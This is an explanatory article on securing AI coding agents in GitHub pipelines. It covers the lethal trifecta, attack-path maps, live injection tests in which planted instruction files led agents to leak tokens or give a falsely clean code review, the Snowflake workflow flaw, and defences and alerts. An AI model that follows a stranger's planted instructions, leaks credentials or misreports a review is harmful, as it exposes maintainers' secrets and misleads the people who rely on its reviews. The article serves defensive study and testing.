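A team can also check an agent for dangerous combinations of access, which doesn't require a full map. The best-known combination is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison named in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a stranger may be able to trick it into sending out private data. Removing any one of them blocks that route.

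The Rule of Two that Microsoft recommends comes from Meta, which published it later in 2025. Meta's version applies to a single session and lets an agent have all three properties (untrustworthy input, sensitive access, and the ability to change things or communicate externally) only if a person supervises it.

Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm because it includes changes to systems or data. An agent that deletes a production database on a stranger's instructions causes serious damage without sending any data out.

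Willison objected that untrustworthy input and the ability to change things can be dangerous even without sensitive access. For example, suppose the invented company's team removes the triage job's access to the deploy role and moves the agent's model key to a separate program. The triage job still reads strangers' text and can change the cache, but it no longer has sensitive access. The nightly job has sensitive access and can publish, but it appears to read nothing from strangers. Each job satisfies the rule because it has only two of the three properties, yet an attacker can still reach both targets through the cache.

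The rule would work better if the team also counted indirect input. The nightly job restores files that a stranger could have influenced, so the team should treat it as having untrustworthy input. The job would then have all three properties and fail the check.

In 2025, Invariant Labs, which is owned by Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, which applies similar reasoning to an agent's tools. It labels tools that bring in untrusted text, read sensitive data or send data out, then looks for sequences of tool calls that combine them dangerously. If an agent can read issues, open files and post comments, the analysis could flag that a malicious issue might lead the agent to copy a private file into a public comment.

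This is more informative than a count of properties because the maintainer can see which tools create the route. But the agent chooses its calls as it works, so the analysis has to consider many sequences that the agent may never use. The analysis also depends on accurate labels. An unrestricted shell can do nearly everything the labels describe, so the analysis will flag almost any agent that has one and reads text from strangers.

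### How far can a team trust the map?

The best public test of an attack graph tool gave poor results. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) set up 199 machines in the networks of eight fictitious organisations. They used MulVAL and a vulnerability scanner to predict which machines an attacker could fully control. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for 48 hours.

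| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the teams fully controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

MulVAL predicted only six of the 40 successful attacks. Machines it rated impossible to control were more than three times as likely to be compromised as those it rated possible to control.

Some of the 74 machines that MulVAL rated as possible to compromise but the teams did not control may have been vulnerable, because the teams had only two days and sometimes found no attack worth trying. The 34 missed attacks are stronger evidence against MulVAL. The scanner had not reported the flaws the attackers used, but adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven predictions. In the other 27 cases, MulVAL also treated a flaw as giving an attacker limited access when it gave full control. After the researchers corrected both problems, MulVAL predicted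 all 40 attacks.

The method of combining rules therefore worked, but the researchers gave it incorrect facts and rules. A pipeline map may start with better facts, because GitHub and AWS can report many permissions directly, so nobody has to guess them from a network scan. Its rules could still be wrong in the same way. For example, a rule that the agent could run only the commands listed as permitted in Google's triage workflow would have left the agent's unrestricted shell off the map.

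Maps can also contain false paths. BloodHound can connect an outsider to a repository and that repository to a cloud role, but SpecterOps warns that the combined path works only if the vulnerable workflow or job has `id-token: write`. A user who doesn't check for this permission could waste time closing a path that doesn't work.

Old data causes both kinds of error. Cartography records when it last updated each point, which helps users notice outdated information. But a recently updated record can still be incomplete. For example, a map built from the npm page that misled Cline's team would have been wrong even when it was new.

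The rules also need updating as researchers find new attack paths. Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* reports that a researcher at BeyondTrust found several new ways to gain permissions through AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. An older map could lack these paths even with perfect data about a company's AgentCore roles. SpecterOps' *Overview* of its GitHub coverage notes that research on GitHub attack paths "is still ongoing".

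A map that shows no attack path is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe. Finding a path is more useful, because a person can check each step and remove an unnecessary permission even if the full attack would have failed.

Vendors have published few figures that would help a buyer judge their maps. Briefly's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub, and Mac environments* quotes a claim that fixing one critical vulnerability blocks more than 17,000 attack paths on average. Path counts can grow quickly without much change in the danger. A route with ten stages and two interchangeable options at each stage contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Closing a trigger they all share would block all 1,024, even though an attacker would have needed only one of them.

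Individual cases are more persuasive. SpecterOps (2026) describes a client where BloodHound showed that any employee with an account provisioned through Okta, a login service, could take over critical GitHub repositories. This case shows that a map can reveal a serious path, but it doesn't show how many other paths the map missed.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many real pipeline attack chains these maps identify in advance. For a fair test, evaluators would save a map on a fixed date and wait for researchers to demonstrate new chains in the same pipelines. They would then count how many of those chains were already on the map, and how many of the map's other paths failed when someone tried them.

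## What do live attack tests find that configuration checks miss?

Scanners and attack-path maps predict what an attacker could do, but only running the workflow shows whether the prediction is right. Wang and colleagues, for example, judged hundreds of workflows exploitable based on their files, without attacking any of them. Lisichkin had to run Gemini CLI to discover that it was not enforcing Google's list of permitted commands.

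Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source program that attacks real agent workflows in temporary repositories. Each run has five steps:

1. GitInject creates a new public repository and adds the workflow, some source code and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It opens a pull request or issue that contains hostile instructions.
3. GitHub runs the workflow on a real runner with a real agent.
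4. GitInject waits for the run to finish and checks what changed in the repository.
5. It deletes the repository, so nothing carries over to the next run.

For most attacks, GitInject checks what happened on GitHub, such as whether a new comment contains a token. This is more reliable than asking the agent, which may describe its work as safe even after an attacker has misled it. Other attacks try to make a code review miss a flaw, which leaves no trace in the repository. For those, a language model judged the review, and the researchers checked every verdict.

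Researchers tested eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. In 15 of these, the attack worked with at least one model. Every provider had at least one high-severity failure. The researchers ran each attack five times with each model they tried, and it either worked all five times or failed all five.

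### An instruction file from a stranger

Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, such as which tests to run or what style to follow. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. Agents give these files more authority than ordinary text because the files normally come from the project's owners. Anthropic's action included an instruction for Claude to "always read and follow" `CLAUDE.md`.

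When an agent reviews a pull request, the runner often holds a copy of the project with the proposed change already applied. If a stranger's change includes an instruction file, the agent may load it before starting the review, as if the owners had written it, even though nobody has accepted the change. Isbarov and colleagues call this config-file injection, and it is their central finding.

GitHub's usual protections are designed to stop an outsider's code from running with the project's permissions. They don't help much here, because the file can be plain English and the agent that follows its instructions already has those permissions.

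In one test, a pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in an unsafe way. The pull request also had an instruction file that told the reviewer, Claude, not to comment on such comparisons because another team supposedly handled them. Claude reported that the comparisons were fine and raised only unrelated problems. Without the file, Claude noticed the flaw.

This attack needs no shell and steals nothing, but a maintainer who trusts the review might merge the flaw. The attack is also hard to filter out, because a real project could reasonably give its reviewer the same instruction.

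### Which models followed the file

The table counts the attacks that worked against each model through text in a pull request or issue, and through an instruction file. It leaves out the Cline workflow and an attack that only wastes money.

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
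| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In total, 4 of 30 attempts worked through text and 14 of 18 worked through an instruction file. These totals cover different sets of attacks, so it is fairer to compare the same instructions by both routes. The researchers made 14 such comparisons with the seven models that followed instruction files. The instructions worked only in the file in ten comparisons and by both routes in the other four.

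Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the malicious instructions in both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these results don't show how their current models would respond. But a maintainer can't assume from them that a newer model will ignore a stranger's instruction file.

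Resistance in five runs is also weak evidence. If an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers use for its true success rate is:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If an attack fails in all five runs, the upper end of the estimated range for its success rate is 43%, so the attack could still work 40% of the time. After 50 failures in 50 runs, the upper end would be about 7%.

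Rewording two of the attacks did not change whether they worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers rewrote each one ten times, and every version worked in an instruction file but failed in the text of a pull request.

The same two attacks also worked through an instruction file in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, in workflows the researchers wrote themselves. On Hugging Face, the credential theft also worked through pull request text. The researchers suspect that the agent there treats instruction files and pull request text alike, but they did not test this.

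### Can a stranger get the file to the agent?

The Gemini results depend on a trigger that the researchers changed. Google's example workflow starts on an ordinary pull request, and GitHub withholds secrets when the request comes from a fork. The researchers switched to `pull_request_target` to make the Gemini key available. Google documents this option with a security warning, so some projects probably use it, but a maintainer who copied the example would still have the ordinary pull request trigger.

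GitHub has made this configuration harder to create by accident. Under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), a workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` checks out the project's default branch unless the workflow specifies otherwise. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout step that blocks fetching a fork's code under this trigger unless the maintainer opts out, and announced that older supported versions would get the same change in July. The protection doesn't cover workflows that are pinned to an exact older version or that fetch the code with their own Git command.

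The researchers left the triggers in the Claude and Codex workflows unchanged, but both actions still require write access by default. In public projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, its sample review workflow also runs only on pull requests from within the same repository, because forks get no secrets. The paper does not explain how its Claude runs got a model key despite these limits. Its Claude results are therefore good evidence of what an agent does with a hostile file, but weaker evidence that a stranger could start the agent in a typical project.

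However, a trusted person can start the agent on a stranger's pull request. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) describes a flaw in the Claude Code Action that made this dangerous. The action read the settings file `.mcp.json` from the proposed change and started every MCP server listed in it. If a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, the stranger could run code on the runner and steal the job's secrets. The check on write access would not have prevented this, because the maintainer had write access.

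Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74. The action now restores that file and the `.claude` folder from the branch the pull request would merge into, according to *CVE-2026-47751* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. When proposing a change to the action's code in late April, mahangu (2026, *fix*) noted that the action already did the same for a `CLAUDE.md` at the top of the project. It did not restore copies in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads.

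This may also affect how to interpret the Opus 4.7 result. Isbarov and colleagues note that the references in their workflows can point to different versions of an action over time. If they tested Opus 4.7 after Anthropic added the protection for `CLAUDE.md`, the action may have removed the hostile file before the model could read it.

The other vendors have left more of the work to maintainers. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* includes a sample review workflow that checks out the project with the proposed change merged in, so a stranger's `AGENTS.md` would reach the runner. OpenAI's security notes tell maintainers to treat such a file as untrusted. According to OSV, Google's April fix for Gemini CLI also stopped unattended runs from trusting the project's folder automatically. But Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* tells maintainers who handle strangers' contributions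 to harden the workflow and then turn that trust back on, so the protection depends on how well they harden it.

### Why simulators missed real attacks

Much of the earlier research on prompt injection used simulators, in which an agent calls imitation tools and a program supplies the responses. Simulators are safe, need few resources, and work well for comparing models. To test how well they predict attacks on real workflows, Isbarov and colleagues added pipeline tasks to three simulators and compared the results with live runs.

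In live runs of 69 attack channels, 14 worked and 55 failed. Each channel combined an attack, a model and a job such as reviewing code.

| Result | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ToolEmu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks identified, of 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Working attacks missed, of 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Failed attacks marked as working, of 55 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the live runs | 73.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% |

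The two worst simulators had the highest agreement figures. A program that called every attack harmless would also have scored 79.7%, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed.

Most of the misses involved credentials left on the runner, such as the workflow token that the checkout step saves by default. On a real runner, a misled agent could find the token and post it in a comment. In a simulator, the agent also followed the attacker's instruction, but the simulator recorded a failed attack because no checkout step had run and the simulated shell returned nothing.

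GitHub's *Checkout v7* notes that since version 6, the checkout step has saved the token in a separate temporary file instead of Git's own settings file. The Claude workflow in the study used version 6, but an instruction file still led two of the three Claude models to leak the token. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a workflow job shares one trust domain by default, so an agent can often reach a credential that another step left there.

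AgentDojo raised eight false alarms because it didn't model some protections. On the real runner, for example, the sandbox removed the token from the agent's environment variables, and the network blocked requests to outside servers.

The miss rates are weak evidence about simulators in general. The 69 channels came from only ten attack tasks, which the researchers combined with five models and two jobs. Six of the ten tasks relied on something that exists only on a real runner, so these simulators were bound to do badly on them. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed the three simulators for this purpose, and that one with a more realistic runner would do better. The comparison does establish why a clean result from a simulator can be wrong, and running the same simulation more often won't fix that.

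Live tests can also mislead if they are run from an account with more access than an attacker would have. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed planting instructions in the output of a failing test. An agent that repairs failed builds would read them and move a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because, for such requests, GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow needs. They dropped the attack from their results.

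### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then measured how several defences affected nine of the attacks, excluding the two that used only issues. They also checked whether the agent could still do five review tasks, such as noticing missing tests or outdated documentation.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Useful tasks that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
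| Do not store the checkout credential | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| The first three defences together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| The first three defences and trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

The one-line setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout step from storing the credential, and it broke none of the useful tasks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. Any later step that pushes code would need another way to log in, so a maintainer should check for such steps before adding the setting.

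That line doesn't protect other credentials. Gemini CLI hides its API key from the commands an agent runs, but the main program still holds it. Instructions in the text of a pull request failed to extract the key from the main program, but the same instructions worked when placed in a `GEMINI.md` file.

Restricting the agent's tools stops the thefts in this test because they all used a shell, but a stranger can still influence the agent's opinion of the code. Removing Markdown files prevents that influence only if the instructions are in a Markdown file. Gemini CLI can also load custom commands from another file format, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as code. The test covered neither, and vendors keep adding such formats. Restoring every agent settings file from a trusted branch is better because it removes the stranger's instructions and keeps the owners', though someone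 still has to keep the list of files up to date.

Two attacks worked even with all three simple defences in place. One put an instruction to approve unsafe code in the pull request's text. The other used a very long pull request to run up the project's model bill, and it worked even on Claude Opus 4.7. Each such pull request added about $1.11 to the bill, or $0.32 if the model refused, so the attack is a nuisance for most projects unless someone automates it.

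The author filter stopped all nine attacks because of how the test was designed. Every attack came from someone outside the trusted list, so the agent never saw it. Adding the three low-overhead defences to the filter brought no further gain in this test, and the agent completed one fewer useful task. They would still be worth having if a trusted person's account were compromised, but the study doesn't measure that.

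A company repository where employees write all the code loses almost nothing by using the filter, but an open-source project that wants an agent to review strangers' contributions would lose most of the agent's benefit.

Human approval has a similar effect. If a maintainer must approve each outsider's run, the agent doesn't start until they do, but it is then as exposed as it would be without the approval step. The researchers left approval out of their measurements, which is reasonable in a study of fully automatic review, so the attack rates don't apply directly to projects that require it. Before approving a run, a maintainer should check whether the pull request changes any file that the agent treats as instructions.

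With only nine attacks and five tasks, a single changed result can shift a count a lot. The low-effort defences could easily rank differently against another set of attacks. The reasons they work are more reliable than the scores, since an agent can't leak a credential that isn't on the machine.

### How to run such a test safely

A team can run this kind of test on its own workflows without writing a real attack. It should copy the workflow and its settings as exactly as possible into a new repository, in a separate organisation that owns nothing valuable. Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created, with their own accounts and keys. Testing a live repository can expose real secrets. In Lisichkin's first test, the live agent in google/draco published a working Gemini key.

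The team should submit the hostile text from a second account without write access, and through a fork if the attack uses a pull request. Otherwise, it could repeat the researchers' mistake with the failing test and report an attack that no outsider can carry out.

The test can use a harmless instruction. For example, a stranger's pull request could add a file with an instruction to end the agent's review with the word "marmalade". If the word appears, the agent read the stranger's file and followed it. The team should also try a file in a subfolder, because protections may cover only the project's top-level folder. This test doesn't show how much damage a stranger could do, since a model that writes "marmalade" might still refuse to reveal a password.

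The team can test for theft with decoy credentials, which look real but give access to nothing. Aikido's test of Gemini CLI also avoided real tokens. Some credentials have to be real for the workflow to run, so the team needs to limit those in other ways.

| Credential | What to use in the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tokens and other stored secrets | Decoys | The test only has to show whether they leak |
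| Workflow token | The real one | GitHub creates it, and it works only on the test repository until the job ends |
| Model key | A separate key with a low spending limit | The agent can't run without one |
| Cloud role | A role in an empty test account | A copy of the real role could reach real systems |

Each decoy credential should have a different value, so the team can tell which one leaked and where it was stored. It should match the length and format of a real credential, because a model may treat an obvious fake differently. Decoys belong wherever the real workflow keeps its secrets, including files that a step creates during the run. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that models don't recognise such files as sensitive.

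After each run, the team should look for the decoys in comments, reviews, new branches, job summaries and logs. Searching for the exact values is not enough, because an agent may encode or shorten a value before posting it, as the Copilot and Claude cases showed. A decoy login for an empty account can help, since the account's records will show any attempt to use it.

A leaked decoy shows that an attacker could take the real credential, but not what they could do with it. A decoy leaked to a log from Cline's nightly workflow would not have revealed that the real token could publish production releases. The team still needs its map to find that out. It can test later steps separately, such as whether a file the triage job saves to the cache turns up in the nightly build. GitInject's eleven attacks don't include cache poisoning or moving from one workflow to another with more permissions.

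GitHub's *TrialOps* describes a command for its Agentic Workflows that can handle part of the setup. The command creates a temporary private repository, runs a workflow there as many times as the user asks, saves the results and can delete the repository afterwards. It starts the workflow manually, so it skips the checks that a stranger's issue or pull request would have to pass. It can therefore help test how the agent responds to a text, but not who can send it one. One of its modes creates real issues and pull requests in a repository the user names, so a hostile test should never use that mode on a working project.

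The team should run each test several times, along with a version that has no hostile text. GitInject takes one to two minutes to set up and run a test, so 50 runs would take less than two hours, which is practical for the few workflows that both read strangers' text and hold valuable credentials.

Tests in public repositories need more care because anyone can read the logs while the test is running. Anthropic warns that its action's full output setting can expose secrets in these logs, and that GitHub's debug mode turns the setting on automatically. Deleting the repository afterwards removes the logs but doesn't revoke the model key, so the team has to do that separately.

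## How can teams stop closed paths from reopening?

Maps and live tests describe a pipeline as it was on a particular day. A maintainer can later reopen a closed path by editing one line of a workflow. This happened in June 2026 at Snowflake, a cloud data company. Wiz's automated tool found the mistake five days later and used it to get into Snowflake's internal Jira, where staff track their work (Wiz, 2026).

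### How Snowflake lost a safeguard

The workflow ran whenever someone opened an issue on the public repository for Snowflake's .NET connector. It used a fixed script, not an AI agent, and had a Jira token. The script originally put the issue's title in a variable, as GitHub recommends. On 18 June, Snowflake merged a pull request that removed this safeguard and put the title directly into a shell command. The new command tried to clean up the title, but too late, because GitHub inserts the title before the shell runs anything.

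The workflow also had a condition that appeared to restrict who could start it by comparing a pull request's author with the name of one bot. Issue events have no pull request, so everyone passed. Even if the condition had worked, it would have excluded only that bot.

Wiz's Red Agent tool found the flaw on 23 June. Its first attack failed with a syntax error, which it corrected, and it had the token within seconds. The token could read Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Snowflake fixed the workflow that day and said it found no evidence of unauthorised access.

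Wiz sells the tool it describes, so it has a reason to make the case sound impressive. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out that Snowflake's logs and Jira permissions are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the access went.

Wiz also incorrectly reported at first that Copilot Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for fixing code, had written the flaw. Copilot's name was on the merged commit because GitHub had combined all the pull request's commits into one, but Copilot had changed a different file. The unsafe line came from a commit dated 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Wiz corrected its post the same day, and its chief technology officer confirmed in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that Copilot had not written the vulnerable lines.

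Wiz and GitHub still disagree about the review. Wiz says GitHub's security scan covered the vulnerable file and missed the flaw, while GitHub says Copilot Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to the code. The Next Web treats these claims as contradictory, but both could be true if a different part of GitHub's security product ran the scan.

### Why a yearly audit is too slow

The unsafe line was about ten months old when Snowflake merged it. Strangers could use it only after the merge, because issue events run the default branch's version of the workflow. An audit in May would have found the main branch safe.

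If a team audits every T days and an attacker finds a new mistake after d days, the chance that an audit comes first is d/T, or 100% if d is larger than T. This assumes the mistake is equally likely to appear on any day between audits and that an audit always finds it. The table sets d to Snowflake's five days and to the three days between Nx adding its vulnerable workflow and the theft of its npm token.

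| Time between audits | Attacker needs five days | Attacker needs three days |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 17% | 10% |
| A week | 71% | 43% |
| A day | 100% | 100% |

Two well-known cases aren't enough to show how quickly attackers usually find mistakes, and some flaws probably go unnoticed for years. Wiz's example also doesn't fully support its claim that automated discovery now takes hours. But even if attackers usually needed a month to find a mistake, a yearly audit would find it first only about 8% of the time.

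### Checking each change before the merge

A team can check a change before it takes effect by comparing the old settings with the proposed ones. The comparison has to cover every connection on the attack-path map, including those that let someone's text influence a job, because a change can open a path without adding permissions. In Snowflake's case, the job had the same Jira token before and after the change, but the change let strangers run commands in the job.

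For each proposed change, an automated check could do the following:

1. Build the map with the old settings and again with the new ones.
2. List the connections that appear only in the new map.
3. For each new connection, find out whether an outsider can reach its starting point and whether its end leads to a protected target, such as a publishing token.
4. Block the change if both are true.

The rule is to block a new connection u → v when an outsider can reach u and a protected target is reachable from v, counting each point as reachable from itself. Both conditions must be checked on the map with the whole change included, in case two new connections form a path together.

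Suppose the invented company with the triage agent has closed all three of its attack paths. Its check might then handle four later proposals like this:

| Proposed change | New connection | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Let the triage agent use one more label | Triage job → label | Allow, because a label leads to no protected target |
| Let the triage job log in to the cloud to read error logs | Triage job → deploy role | Block, because outsiders can influence the job and the role can create administrators |
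| Let a staff-only test job take the deploy role | Test job → deploy role | Allow, because outsiders can't reach the test job |
| Later, start the test job on strangers' pull requests | Outsider → test job | Block, because the test job can now take the role |

The third and fourth changes are dangerous only in combination, and someone reviewing the fourth might not know that a colleague had made the third. A better alternative to the second proposal is a separate role that can only read the error logs.

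GitHub's tool for agent workflows runs some checks when it compiles a workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a strict mode rejects write permissions and wildcard network addresses, and maintainers can add scanners such as zizmor and poutine. These checks apply fixed rules to one workflow and don't work out what someone could reach with its access. For example, GitHub lets an agent workflow have `id-token: write` and shows only a reminder to check the cloud provider's trust policy. The reminder doesn't count as a warning, so a team that blocks every change with warnings would still accept a workflow with this permission.

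Some changes don't go through the compiler. Maintainers can edit the agent's written instructions without recompiling, and GitHub applies the new text on the next run. Administrators can also change a cloud policy or an organisation's default permissions without changing the repository. The team should run the same check on its cloud policies before changing them, and rebuild the whole map every night to catch anything changed by hand.

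The check should also treat any condition it can't interpret as one that outsiders can get past, even if the condition looks protective, until someone tests the workflow from an account without special access. That would have been the right way to treat Snowflake's bot condition.

### Exceptions that expire

Sometimes a team will need to merge a change that the check blocks. If the only way to do that is to turn the check off, somebody eventually will, and may forget to turn it back on. It is safer to allow one connection for a limited time. For the error-log proposal, the record might look like this:

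| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Connection | Triage job → deploy role |
| Reason | The agent needs error logs while the cloud team creates a narrower role |
| Owner | The engineer who will remove the connection |
| Approver | A release manager who did not write the change |
| Temporary safeguard | An alert if the triage job uses the role for anything except reading logs |
| Expiry | Three days after approval |

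When an exception expires, the system should remove the access automatically, because a reminder email is easy to ignore. Extending the access should require a new approval. Neither the agent nor any workflow it can influence should be able to edit the list of exceptions, because a misled agent could otherwise approve its own access.

### Separating reading from acting

Teams will have fewer changes to block if the job that reads strangers' text has little access to start with. GitHub's Agentic Workflows put the agent in one job and its writes in others. *Security Architecture* and GitHub's account of the design describe the main stages:

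1. The agent reads the issue in a job with a read-only token. A separate program holds the key for its language model, and a firewall limits its network connections.
2. If the agent wants to add a label, it records a structured request. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
3. A second AI agent, which also has no write access, examines the request for leaked secrets and malicious code.
4. If the request passes, a separate job filters it and applies the label, using a token with only the permissions it needs.

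GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) expresses the separation as a rule that a program can check:

permissions(agent job) ∩ {write permissions} = ∅

The job that runs the agent must have no write permissions. It must also pass its requests as stored files, not through environment variables or a shared disk.

The write job accepts only the kinds of request that maintainers have listed. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives default limits of one new issue, one comment and three labels per run, and maintainers can specify which labels the agent may use. If they allow only "bug" and "enhancement", a stranger who persuades the agent to choose "birthday" still can't get that label applied. By default, the agent also can't choose which issue to change. Google's example workflow lacked that limit and accepted whatever issue number Gemini returned.

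A misled agent can still do harm within these limits, for example by labelling a serious bug as an enhancement. The separation also doesn't restrict what the agent reads, which is why it didn't stop the GitLost leak.

The second agent could have detected such a leak, but it is not a reliable safeguard. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it uses the same AI engine as the first agent by default, so text that misleads one might mislead the other. If the check crashes, though, nothing gets written.

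Maintainers can also add connections back. One of the permitted requests, `dispatch-workflow`, lets the agent ask to start another workflow. Lisichkin's attack on Gemini CLI needed a similar ability, so the check on each change should treat this setting as a new connection.

### What the separation costs

The extra jobs take time and use pipeline minutes and AI credit on every run. Large code changes can make the second agent time out, and false alarms can block legitimate work. These drawbacks are modest for an issue labeller, which nobody is waiting on. Isbarov and colleagues tested simpler defences and found that some of them also stopped the agent from completing a useful task.

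Maintainers can also make the write jobs wait for a named reviewer, though this is slower. According to GitHub's specification, manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That is true for labeling, but a short wait is usually worth it for a release or a cloud deployment.

The lost functions may bother maintainers more:

| What stops working | Why | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
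| Automatic tests on the agent's pull requests | GitHub doesn't automatically run them when a workflow's default token opened the request | Store a personal token that can write code |
| Reading strangers' issues in a public repository | GitHub hides text from people outside the project by default | Turn the filter off for that workflow |
| Linking to an issue the agent has just requested | The issue doesn't exist until the write job runs | Use a temporary ID, or start a second workflow afterwards |

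The first workaround creates the kind of long-lived credential that attackers look for. A project with only a few such pull requests could have a maintainer start the tests by hand instead. If the project does store the token, the agent's job should never receive it.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes filtering strangers' text as the counterpart to limiting what an agent can write. But a public triage agent can't do its job with the filter on, so the workflow most exposed to strangers gets no protection from it.

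SSW, a software consultancy, gives an example of the third problem. Its agent was supposed to create issues and then link to them in pull requests, but the issues did not exist yet. SSW solved this by starting a second agent workflow after the first. This works, but it adds another connection for the team to map.

### How to prove that a credential is dead

Closing an attack path doesn't invalidate a credential that someone has already copied. Snowflake fixed its workflow on 23 June but didn't replace the Jira token until 24 June, so Wiz's copy may have kept working after the fix. Teams should revoke exposed credentials at least as quickly as they repair the workflow.

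It should then try to use the credential, because a dashboard can be incomplete, as Cline found. A reliable test has four steps:

1. Before revoking the credential, use it for a harmless request that returns the name of the account it belongs to. This confirms that the team has the right credential and a request that works.
2. Revoke it.
3. Repeat the same request from the same machine.
4. Try again an hour later, in case the service was slow to apply the change.

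The first step matters because a refusal on its own proves little.

| Before revocation | Afterwards | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Refused as invalid | This service no longer accepts the credential |
| Accepted | Accepted | The team revoked the wrong credential, or the change hasn't taken effect |
| Accepted | No reply | The service or network may be down, so repeat the test |
| Refused | Refused | The value or the request may be wrong, so the test proves nothing |

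A credential may still be valid even if a service refuses a request, because the account may only lack permission for that particular action. Testing the credential by requesting the account's name avoids most of this confusion.

If a credential is leaking, the team should revoke it without waiting to perfect the test. A person should run the test without printing the credential in a log, and repeat it for every service that accepts the credential.

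The team also has to look for anything the thief obtained with the stolen credential, such as temporary cloud credentials or a new administrator role like UNC6426's, because a successful revocation test doesn't detect either.

### Runtime alerts as the last safeguard

Alerts can catch attack paths that the other checks missed. They come last because Red Agent had Snowflake's token within seconds of its second attempt, and few people could respond that quickly. An alert is more likely to limit what a thief does next than to prevent the theft.

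Alerts are easier to write for an agent with a narrow job. A triage agent needs to contact GitHub and its model provider, so nearly any other connection is suspicious.

| Signal | Why it is suspicious | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The triage job requests a cloud role | Sorting issues needs no cloud account | Block the role and stop the workflow |
| The job contacts an unknown host | It may be sending data out | Stop the job and revoke its credentials |
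| The agent opens a credential file | It needs no stored passwords | Check the run and revoke anything it read |
| A key appears from a new address | Someone may have copied it | Revoke the key and review its recent use |

GitHub's Agentic Workflows supply some of this evidence by logging traffic at the firewall, model requests at a proxy and tool calls at a gateway. A team still has to write the alerts and make sure serious ones page someone, which Hugging Face's system failed to do.

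Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends keeping alerts for stolen credentials and unusual connections switched on even when an approved agent triggers them. This is sensible because an approved agent can still be misled. Elastic matched its rules to public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and replayed the attack with mock data, so its work doesn't show how many real attacks the rules would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

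One of Elastic's rules detects the first time an identity sends AWS a request to look up which account its credentials belong to. Intruders often send this request to find out what they have stolen. A team would use the same harmless request to test an AWS key before revoking it, which may set off the alert. The team should warn whoever is on call beforehand and, if no alert arrives, find out why.
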